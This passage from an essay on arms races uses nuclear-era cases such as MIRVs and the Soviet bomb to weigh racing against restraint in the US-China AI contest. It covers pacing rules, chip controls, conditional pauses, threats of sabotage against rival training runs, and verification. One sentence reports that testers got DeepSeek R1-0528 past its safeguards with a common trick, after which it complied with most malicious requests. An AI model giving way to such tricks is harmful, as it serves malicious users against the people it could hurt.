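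American officials feared that the Soviets would soon be able to destroy about 90% of the Minuteman force in a surprise attack. Soviet documents that Podvig studied show that this was a large overestimate. American intelligence put the average miss of the improved Soviet missiles at 220 to 280 metres, while Soviet planners put it at 350 to 400. Podvig calculates that the Soviets' ability to destroy silos in 1991 barely matched what American intelligence had credited them with ten years earlier. Even then, American submarines and bombers could have retaliated.

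The danger was therefore smaller than it looked, but fear of it helped win support for the ten-warhead MX missile, a more accurate submarine missile and, eventually, President Reagan's missile defence programme. The Soviets felt no safer. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* describes interviews in which nearly all the former officials said they had thought the United States was preparing to strike first.

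### What officials said afterwards

In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters he wished he had considered the consequences of MIRVs more carefully five years earlier. But Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist, argues in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) that Kissinger and the other participants knew what would follow and accepted it. The 1969 warning about 3,200 warheads supports Krepon's argument.

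Kissinger gave his reasons in *A New Approach to Arms Control*, an essay in Time. MIRVs were the only new offensive programme with funding while the Soviets were quickly adding missiles. The administration doubted that Soviet missiles would become accurate enough to threaten American silos in the foreseeable future. He also said that the Soviets had ignored American hints about a ban, but this is a weak excuse because the White House had forbidden its negotiators to propose one in 1969.

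In 1985, Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, still defended the decision to put multiple warheads on each missile. He argued that this meant more warheads would survive a Soviet first strike, and that Congress would not have paid for a larger missile force. William Hyland, who was close to Kissinger, wrote in 1987 that the decision had damaged American security. But he doubted that Nixon could have forced a ban through the Pentagon and then persuaded the Soviets to accept it.

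The best defence of the decision is that the Soviets would have developed MIRVs anyway. American intelligence saw signs of a Soviet programme in June 1969, and Harold Brown, a later defence secretary, said of the Soviets, "When we build, they build; when we stop building, they build." If so, holding back alone might have achieved little. But that would not mean the United States had to put MIRVs in silos, since it could have relied on submarines for the extra warheads. Nixon and Kissinger were also wrong about how long the lead would last. A country whose rival will catch up in four or five years gets T only briefly and then gets P.

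### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union had only a small atomic project when the United States bombed Hiroshima. Two weeks later, on 20 August 1945, Stalin put Lavrentiy Beria in charge of a committee to build a bomb as fast as possible. The country had lost much of its western industry in the war, but the project's leaders got whatever they asked for. In 1950 the CIA estimated that between 330,000 and 460,000 people worked on it, many of them prisoners who dug mines and built factories. The first test, on 29 August 1949, used a close copy of the American plutonium bomb, whose design Klaus Fuchs and other spies had supplied.

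The Soviet atomic bomb program after August 1945 is probably the best case for the claim that a country has no choice but to race. Stalin did not need to estimate how likely his rival was to get the bomb, because the United States already had it and had used it twice. If he held back, he would depend on American goodwill for as long as the US monopoly lasted.

Racing would have attracted the Soviets even if the Americans had agreed to give up their bombs. The plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946 would have put dangerous atomic work everywhere under an international authority. The United States would surrender its bombs only after the controls were in place, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviets replied that the United States should give up its bombs first. But American scientists would still have known how to make more, and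 the Soviets would not, so the United States could have rearmed first if the agreement broke down. For a country without that knowledge, joint restraint would have looked much like second place. Racing alone (T) therefore ranked above joint restraint (R), just as racing together (P) ranked above holding back alone (S), which made racing the better choice whatever the Americans did.

The Soviet Union had no good substitute for a bomb of its own, and without one its position would have worsened every year as the American arsenal grew. Stalin did manage well without a bomb during the American monopoly, when Washington got little from him, but the American arsenal was still small then. Truman, by contrast, could have waited on the hydrogen bomb in 1950 because the United States already had a large atomic arsenal.

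### What Soviet haste cost

The Soviets made their plutonium at a secret complex in the Urals, later called Mayak. In January 1949 its first large reactor had to stop because the aluminium tubes that held the uranium were corroding and leaking. Uranium was scarce, and making a new load would have delayed the bomb, so the managers chose to salvage the old load. Workers pulled out about 39,000 pieces of highly radioactive uranium, sorted them, and put the usable ones back. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, joined in and received a dangerous dose of radiation.

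Workers at the reactor that year received an average dose nearly 50 times today's usual limit of 20 millisieverts a year. Doctors eventually diagnosed chronic radiation sickness in more than a thousand people who had worked at the complex.

From 1949 the plant also poured liquid radioactive waste into the Techa river, where villagers got water for themselves and their animals. About 28,000 people lived along the affected banks, and the government moved about 7,500 of them away. In September 1957 a waste tank exploded after its cooling system failed, contaminating at least 15,000 square kilometres. The authorities evacuated more than 10,000 people, many of them only months later.

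Haste explains only part of the contamination from the Soviet plutonium plant at Mayak. The plant dumped the most waste into the Techa River in 1950 and 1951, after the first Soviet bomb test in 1949, and the explosion there happened in 1957. Secrecy and indifference to the people nearby caused much of the harm. The American plutonium plant at Hanford also polluted its surroundings, though less severely.

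A dominant reason to build a bomb does not justify every shortcut. In hindsight, the Soviet Union could have spent another year on waste tanks and safer procedures without being attacked. Stalin could not be sure of that in 1949, but nothing suggests that he or Beria weighed the risk of delay against the harm to workers and villagers.

The Soviet test prompted the United States to pursue the hydrogen bomb, and the United States kept expanding its arsenal. The Soviet Union therefore faced many more American weapons in 1953 than in 1949. It was probably still safer than it would have been without a bomb, because it was acquiring the power to retaliate.

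### Do arms races lead to war?

Political scientists have looked for a general pattern by counting disputes in which states threatened or used force. *Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace, 1979) studied 99 disputes between major powers. Wallace estimated how fast each side's military spending had been growing before the dispute, multiplied the two rates, and classified a high product as an arms race.

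| | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Paul Diehl, another political scientist, could not reproduce Wallace's figures. Wallace had multiplied the two sides' growth rates, so a one-sided build-up could count as a race. Growth of 20% on one side and 5% on the other gives the same result as 10% on both. He had also split the world wars into pairs of countries and counted each pair as a separate war, and these pairs made up most of his 23 cases. When Diehl recoded the data, the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance.

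In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Susan Sample tried to settle the argument by combining different measures of arms races with different lists of disputes. She found a significant link between arms races and escalation in every combination, and removing the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference. The figures in the table use Diehl's measure on a larger set of disputes. Her later work found the link mainly before 1945, so it may not apply to races between nuclear powers.

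Even a reliable link would not show that racing causes war. States arm when they have serious disputes, and serious disputes are more likely to end in war. Suppose that 35% of serious disputes and 4% of minor ones become wars, whether or not anyone has been racing. If 72% of the disputes that follow an arms race are serious, but only 14% of the others are, then the war rates are 26% and 8%. These match Sample's percentages, even though racing has no effect in this example. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, therefore asked researchers to find out whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious.

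The figures could also miss a benefit of arming. They cover only disputes that happened, so they omit any that a build-up deterred. Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito built a model in which some arms races make war less likely and some disarmament makes it more likely. A critique, *Arms Races and War Initiation*, showed that their results depended on questionable assumptions about when a country would launch a nuclear attack. The statistics do rule out the idea that an arms race usually ends in war, since about three quarters of Sample's disputes after a race did not escalate to war.

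### When arming is a country's best option

In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous*, the political scientist Charles Glaser asks whether a build-up protects a country better than restraint or an agreement would. He calls the build-up suboptimal if it does not. He thinks it is incomplete to ask only whether arms races cause war, because a country may face a rival so dangerous that arming is its best option even if arming makes war more likely.

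Whether a country has to race depends partly on its power, because a country that can't keep up in a race gains little by starting one. It also depends on Jervis's two conditions: whether defence has the advantage over offence, and whether a rival can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The rival's motives matter too. As Glaser notes in *Fear Factor* (2024), the standard advice is to deter a greedy state, but an insecure one raises the security dilemma, in which arming for defence can make the rival feel more threatened.

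Britain's claim that it had to build up its navy holds up fairly well. It could afford to outbuild Germany, it had no other protection against defeat at sea, and Germany had rejected limits. Germany's claim does not hold up, because Britain had the money and the motive to stay ahead. The American claim about MIRVs probably fails too, because the weapons favoured attack, the Soviets were able to copy them, and the US government never seriously explored a ban that it could have monitored. The Soviet Union's claim that it had to build an atomic bomb holds up, but that does not justify its disregard for safety at Mayak.

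### Racing and restraint compared

| Race | What the country wanted | What it paid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, battleships | British acceptance as an equal | Naval spending nearly doubled | Stayed behind and made Britain more hostile |
| Britain, battleships | Command of the sea | Naval spending rose by more than half | Kept it |
| United States, MIRVs | A lasting lead in warheads | New missiles, and later programmes to protect them | Kept an overall lead but lost it on land |
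| Soviet Union, atomic bomb | An end to the American monopoly | A vast effort, with sick workers and poisoned land | Succeeded in four years |

These races did more damage than most of the cases of restraint, but the two groups differ because countries usually gave up weapons they valued little and raced for weapons they thought vital. Famous races are also a biased sample, because historians write more about races that preceded a war or caused a scare than about build-ups that kept the peace or costly projects that came to nothing.

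A decision to race or hold back should be judged against what would have happened otherwise, rather than against how safe the country was before. Britain had a smaller lead at sea in 1914 than in 1898, and so was less safe, but it would have been even less safe if it had let Germany overtake it. Similarly, the Soviet germ arsenal grew after the United States renounced its own germ weapons in 1969, but keeping them would not have made the Soviet arsenal smaller.

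It is fairer to compare one country's choices at different times. Britain raced against Germany before 1914 and cut its forces under the Ten Year Rule after 1919. It made sense to race while a rival was building a fleet across the North Sea and to hold back while no such rival existed. Britain's mistakes were ordering extra ships in 1909 based on an inflated estimate of German shipbuilding and letting its arms industry decay in the 1920s.

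In 1969, Nixon gave up germ weapons without waiting for the Soviets to do the same, but he pressed on with MIRVs to stay ahead of them. The Soviets cheated on the germ weapons treaty and copied the MIRVs. Their cheating did the United States almost no harm, while their MIRVs made American missiles more vulnerable and frightened American officials into buying new ones. Nixon had given up the weapon he valued less, so the comparison doesn't show that restraint on MIRVs would have done as little harm. Still, the better way to make either decision was to ask what the United States would need once the Soviets had the weapon too, as Nixon did for germ weapons.

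## What can be done between racing and stopping

In 1969 Nixon could have put extra warheads only on submarines, a middle course between a full race and a halt. People who say America must race on AI also tend to leave out the options in between. How many of those options the United States can safely take depends on how far ahead of China it is.

### How far ahead the United States is

America's lead over China is much larger in computing power than in models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 blog post, put America's total computing power at ten times China's and estimated that this amounted to a lead of one to two years. It also cited a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that in 2026 America would add 31 times as much new computing power as China if nobody smuggles chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continues.

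More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, cites an analysis of company plans projecting that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In November Bessent said that China was probably "many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

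In May, Anthropic put the American lead over China in AI models at "at least several months." The Council on Foreign Relations quotes an earlier guess by David Sacks, made while he was Trump's AI adviser, that China was perhaps three to six months behind. Both estimates predate most of the acceleration that Amodei described in September, and that acceleration could have widened or narrowed the gap. Both also rest mainly on released models, so if an American company had a much stronger unreleased model, it would be further ahead than outsiders could tell.

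### How the leader speeds up its rival

If ten times the computing power provides a lead of one to two years, a lead of only a few months in models is shorter than expected. This is partly because Chinese companies follow quickly, which gives them what the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* calls a "second-mover advantage".

One method is distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. Anthropic is both a victim and a competitor of those laboratories, but it also quotes a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese companies use distillation to avoid building their own sources of training data.

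Chinese companies also use American chips that they can't legally buy. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres. This was possible because export law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use.

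Open release spreads progress fastest, since anyone can download the model. China gives away more through open release than it takes. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, reports that people downloaded Alibaba's open Qwen models three billion times in six months. But Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories have begun withholding their best models.

Because of all this copying, an American slowdown also slows China, so it shrinks the American lead by less than the time America loses. Suppose half of China's progress depends on having new American work to copy. If America loses four months by slowing down, China loses two, and the lead shrinks by two. The half is an invented figure, and the true share would fall as China caught up and had less left to copy.

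### What safety rules would use up

Astral Codex Ten tried to estimate how much safety laws would shrink a country's lead in AI. The laws discussed in 2025 mostly required the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help to attack infrastructure or make biological weapons. The post estimated that such tests might cost a company $25 million, which is at most 0.1% of the $25 billion to $75 billion that training a model like GPT-6 might cost. People at AI companies said that delay and complexity would add to this, and suggested a figure of 1% of training costs. The next demands, for outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1%.

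An American company that could train a model ten times as large as China's best could therefore still train one 9.8 times as large. The post equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. By that conversion, the lead lost is proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which costs rise.

| Change | American advantage afterwards | Lead used up |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules add 2% to training costs | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
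| Safety rules add 10% | 9.1 times | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Ten separate rules each add 10% | 3.9 times | 5 to 10 months |
| Chip sales to China cut the advantage to twofold | 2 times | 8 to 17 months |

The last row covers the post's main complaint. The post argued that selling advanced chips to China could shrink the advantage to about twofold, a far larger reduction than any safety rule would cause, and that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including Sacks, wanted to loosen the chip controls. Some safety rules might even extend the lead. California's law, for instance, requires companies to explain how they protect unreleased models from theft, and better protection would make those models harder to steal.

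One weakness of the calculation is that it measures America's lead in computing power, where it is furthest ahead, and its lead in models is smaller. Another is that it treats a safety rule as an expense, when a 60-day waiting period delays a company by 60 days however many chips it owns. The post did say that stricter rules could one day slow America substantially, but described this as a concern for the 2030s. By November 2026 Amodei was proposing waiting periods and a government power to block the training or internal use of a dangerous model.

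Sacks and others might also object that the first small rule makes the next one easier to pass. The table gives that worry some support, since ten rules that each cause a moderate delay could use up the whole lead in models. That is a reason to add up the delays as rules accumulate, but it doesn't show that the first rule would slow the country too much.

### Pacing the American companies

Amodei's September plan had three steps. In the first, each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators, and a White House accord on AI has recommended similar measures to the whole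 industry.

The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law, so they would need government help. In the third step, the democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they could verify it.

In November Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation, which cover risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general. The speed limit, the most specific of the new ideas, would bar a much more capable model from helping to build its successors for its first 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait. Customers might still be able to use the model during that time. The rule is aimed at the feedback loop in which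 each model speeds up work on the next.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated how much time such rules would gain. His figures are the middle of wide ranges. The figure for the longer wait assumes, generously by his own account, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

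| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Anthropic has promised to try the 14-day version. Postponing a large training run for six weeks while other research continued would achieve much less. In Lifland's model, the gain is two or three days, though he thinks that is slightly too low.

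The United States could wait 14 days and still be ahead under any of the estimates of its lead. Waiting 60 to 90 days would use up most or all of a three- to six-month lead if China continued at full speed, and perhaps half as much if China relied heavily on copying.

Amodei also hopes to gain a year or two for safety research without giving up America's lead, but a lead of several months is too short for that. The lead would have to grow first, and Anthropic argued in a paper in May that stricter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Unless China agrees to slow down too, Amodei's slowdown therefore depends on the export controls he advocates.

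Domestic pacing has one advantage over an agreement between countries because American companies share a government. If each company would slow down only if the others did, Congress could require them all to slow down. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, thinks the strongest pressure on American companies comes from one another, despite their talk about China. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace. A law would also partly address Karpf's objection to the industry regulating itself, though companies would surely try to shape the law.

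### The case that any slowdown hands China the lead

Leavy argues that there are two ways to win in AI, and that Amodei's plan would damage both. A country can build the open models that everyone else builds on, or reach superintelligence first. Amodei wants inspectors, tests before release, and an owner who can withdraw a model if something goes wrong, but nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded. China already leads in open models, and Leavy thinks their spread through the developing world gives the country enormous influence.

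Other evidence makes the argument stronger than Leavy's version. The American lead in models may be only a few months, so a moderate delay could end it. If AI is starting to speed up AI research, a month lost now could grow into a larger gap later. American limits would be public, because Congress would have to pass them and outside evaluators would report on them, while Chinese companies could agree to the same limits and quietly ignore them.

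A Chinese lead might also be worse for safety. Anthropic cites a test by an American government centre in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. If the United States slowed down for safety and China took the lead, the world's most powerful models might have the weakest safeguards.

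This is a strong argument against a long halt by the United States alone, but a much weaker one against a two-week wait or tests that add 1% to costs. American speed also did not prevent China's lead in open models, which arose while American companies were going as fast as they could. Lawmakers could limit the rules to the most capable models and exempt smaller open ones.

The argument against delaying by several months depends on how fast China is moving and how much of its progress comes from copying, and neither clearly favours racing. China is short of chips, and it can't copy a model that America hasn't built yet. But a government that planned such a delay would be taking a serious risk unless it could also slow China down or change course quickly.

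### Commitments that lapse

A country can limit the risk by promising restraint only as long as its rival does the same. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and convince China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a mutual slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland would have the United States resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China" while trying to slow China down.

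Suppose the United States is six months ahead and pauses for three months, while China continues at full speed. The United States then takes a month to conclude that China isn't stopping and another month to get its research moving again. It has lost five months and is still one month ahead. If it had started with a three-month lead, the same pause would leave it two months behind. Copying would make both results less extreme, but a conditional pause still suits a country with a large lead best, and a country with a small lead would have to keep its pause short.

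The weak point is when the commitment is supposed to lapse. China could keep the talks going while its companies kept working, and American officials who had staked their careers on the talks might be slow to admit it. The United States could also make the opposite mistake and take ordinary Chinese progress for cheating. It would therefore have to decide before the pause began what evidence would end it. It would also have to stay ready to resume, unlike in 1961, when it was not ready to resume atmospheric nuclear tests.

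Amodei rejects a pause and Lifland wants one mainly because they disagree about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and says little about needing China's cooperation to do so. Lifland thinks researchers need many years, rather than a year or two, to learn how to align superintelligent AI. If Lifland is right, no American lead is long enough for that work, and the United States needs an agreement with China.

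### Export controls

Chip controls slow the rival without needing its consent. In the game, they raise S, because a country that holds back loses less to a slower rival. Anthropic argues that they also make agreement easier, because China will take safety talks more seriously when America is far ahead.

American controls on chip exports to China have a mixed record. Executives of Chinese AI companies say that a shortage of chips is their main constraint, and they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the controls' effect. But some chips still get past the controls. In 2025 the American agency that enforces them had an annual budget of about $50 million for stopping smuggling, according to Astral Codex Ten. American presidents also change the rules. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, complained that Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China contradicted his aim of technological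 pre-eminence. In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the controls again and restricted the use of American chips in foreign data centres. According to Bessent, the H200 is still the best chip China can buy under licence, and China has ordered few of them.

In the long run, controls may speed up the industry they are meant to hold back. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says the restrictions that began in October 2022 "turbocharged" China's push for self-sufficiency. Anthropic replies that China was already spending heavily on chips before then and still can't make enough. Both can be right, because controls can increase China's effort while keeping its output low for several years. Astral Codex Ten thought China expected to need about ten years to catch up.

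Controls also affect how China interprets an American offer to slow down. Thorbecke reports that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could be another attempt to contain China. Washington will do little to ease that suspicion if it tightens chip controls and then proposes guardrails in the same week. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the new controls among the things most likely to strain relations after the November summit.

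### Threatening to throttle

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) that China won't accept a pacing deal that keeps it in second place for good. They want the United States to threaten to throttle China unless it accepts a deal that binds both countries. Chips are the obvious supply to restrict, but Washington could threaten other trade as well.

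The numbers from the prisoner's dilemma show what such a threat has to do. If joint restraint were worth 3 to China and a joint race 2, China would already prefer the deal. But if the deal freezes China in second place, it might be worth only 1.5, and China then prefers the race, as Germany did when it turned down Churchill's naval holiday. If throttling would take a point from China during the race, the race is worth only 1 and the deal is better. Keeping China to the deal afterwards is harder. Racing alone is worth 4, so the penalty for cheating would have to exceed 2.5, and China would have to expect to be caught.

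The threat works only if the penalty depends on what China does. If China faced the same chip controls whether it raced or held back, they would hurt it equally either way and give it no reason to hold back. This is a problem for Amodei, who wants talks with China "while also holding the line on export controls". The United States can't keep controls on the same chips to protect its lead and also offer to relax them in exchange for Chinese restraint.

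China can also retaliate. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* explains that the country has become less dependent on the American market and has shown it will withhold critical minerals and magnets. A throttle is a less believable threat if using it hurts both countries. When Washington added tariffs and technology curbs before the autumn summit, analysts quoted in Yang's *Will Donald Trump's China squeeze for summit leverage actually work?* (2026) warned that the pressure could sour the meeting.

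Thorbecke objects to linking talks about AI's gravest dangers to the rest of the economic contest, because either government could then trade safety for something else. Keeping them separate would protect a modest exchange of information from the next tariff dispute. But it would also leave the United States with little to offer or threaten if it wanted China to slow down, which is harder to get than an exchange of information.

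### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that countries may restrain each other without a treaty, because each can sabotage the other's most dangerous project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A country that saw its rival nearing a decisive advantage could corrupt the rival's training runs, attack its data centres with malicious software or, as a last resort, bomb them. If both countries expect this, neither has much reason to try for dominance.

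The threat of sabotage lowers T, the expected payoff from racing alone. Suppose racing alone is worth 4 if it succeeds and only 1 if the rival wrecks the project, while joint restraint is worth 3. Racing alone is then worth less than joint restraint if the chance of successful sabotage is above one third. The threat also protects a country that has held back, because it could still stop a rival that cheated.

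In the equilibrium of Root's one-shot model, both countries carry out the sabotage, whereas under deterrence the threat alone would be enough. He then adds repeated rounds, pre-emptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that an AI breakthrough might produce, and finds that each makes the situation less stable. The result for repeated rounds contrasts with the model by Abraham and colleagues, in which the threat of a later race can sustain restraint. Root finds conditions for cooperation only when he includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse and loss of control.

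Sabotage is also a poor tool for controlling gradual progress, though it might deter an open bid for dominance. Nobody can point to the training run that turns a strong model into one that gives a decisive advantage, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. A government that waits for certainty may therefore attack too late, and one that attacks early may start a war over an ordinary product. Fear of attack gives both sides a reason to hide and scatter their data centres, which makes any agreement harder to check. An attack that destroys buildings leaves the researchers and their ideas, so it may delay a rival by only a year or two.

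### What each side could check

Every option that depends on Chinese behaviour needs some way to observe it. Large data centres are the easiest thing to observe because they take a year or more to build and use as much electricity as a city. Satellites can photograph their cooling equipment and power lines, but can't show what the computers inside are doing.

Chips could report roughly where they are. A chip would answer coded messages from servers in known places, and because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply would prove that the chip was near the server. This could expose smuggling, but it wouldn't cover chips made in China. The Chinese government also distrusts the idea. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the company's H20 chips contained hidden tracking or shutdown functions.

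Someone has to be inside a company to learn what it is doing with its chips. American companies have begun to admit evaluators, but Chinese companies are much less open. Anthropic reports that in 2025 only three of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results.

No country has tried to verify an AI slowdown, so the times in this table are rough judgements.

| Breach | What would reveal it | How soon |
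|---|---|---|
| Building a huge new data centre | Satellite pictures and power supplies | Months before it opens |
| Smuggling chips that report their location | A missing or late reply | Days or weeks |
| Smuggling ordinary chips | Informants, journalists or prosecutors | Months or years |
| Secret training in an existing data centre, with inspectors | Computer records and staff interviews | Weeks |
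| The same, without inspectors | Spies, leaks or the finished model | Perhaps only at release |
| Using a stolen model or a better algorithm | Spies or leaks | Unpredictable |

The time it takes to detect cheating matters because, as Fudenberg and Koh showed, pacing can fail if detection is slow enough. A leader can survive a delay shorter than its lead, but a follower has no such margin and should want stricter inspection of the leader. In this case, the follower is also the more secretive country. The two sides could still reach a deal without trusting each other, and the Center for American Progress argues that a deal needs mutual self-interest instead. But self-interest keeps a country honest only if it would lose something by cheating, which usually requires someone to detect the cheating.

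### The talks of September and November 2026

After Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, the United States and China published nearly identical promises, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. They set up a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

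The two texts use different names for the technology. The White House said both sides would call it "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's State Council kept calling it AI. Neither text defines an incident, and two governments that can't settle on a name may also struggle to agree on what counts as one. By 17 November, public statements still hadn't explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

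Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported agreement on minimum guardrails but did not list them. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described the two leaders as further apart. The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

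The official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), mentions no such agreement. It reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, and that Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence. Bessent's descriptions also varied. In one, humans were to take part in "any military decisions", and in another, the rule covered only a "major military operation". The first would apply to a drone choosing a target, but the second might not.

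| Subject | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Written statements by both governments, September |
| Channel for AI incidents | Written statements by both governments, September |
| Minimum guardrails | News reports of the November meeting |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's interview, November |
| AI under human control | Xi's remarks in the Chinese account, November |

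None of the written commitments limits how fast either country develops AI. Before the September summit, Campbell (2026) judged in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but that the two leaders might cooperate on its most dangerous risks. The incident channel is a small example of such cooperation, and could give each government early warning of a runaway system that started in the other country, if that country chose to call.
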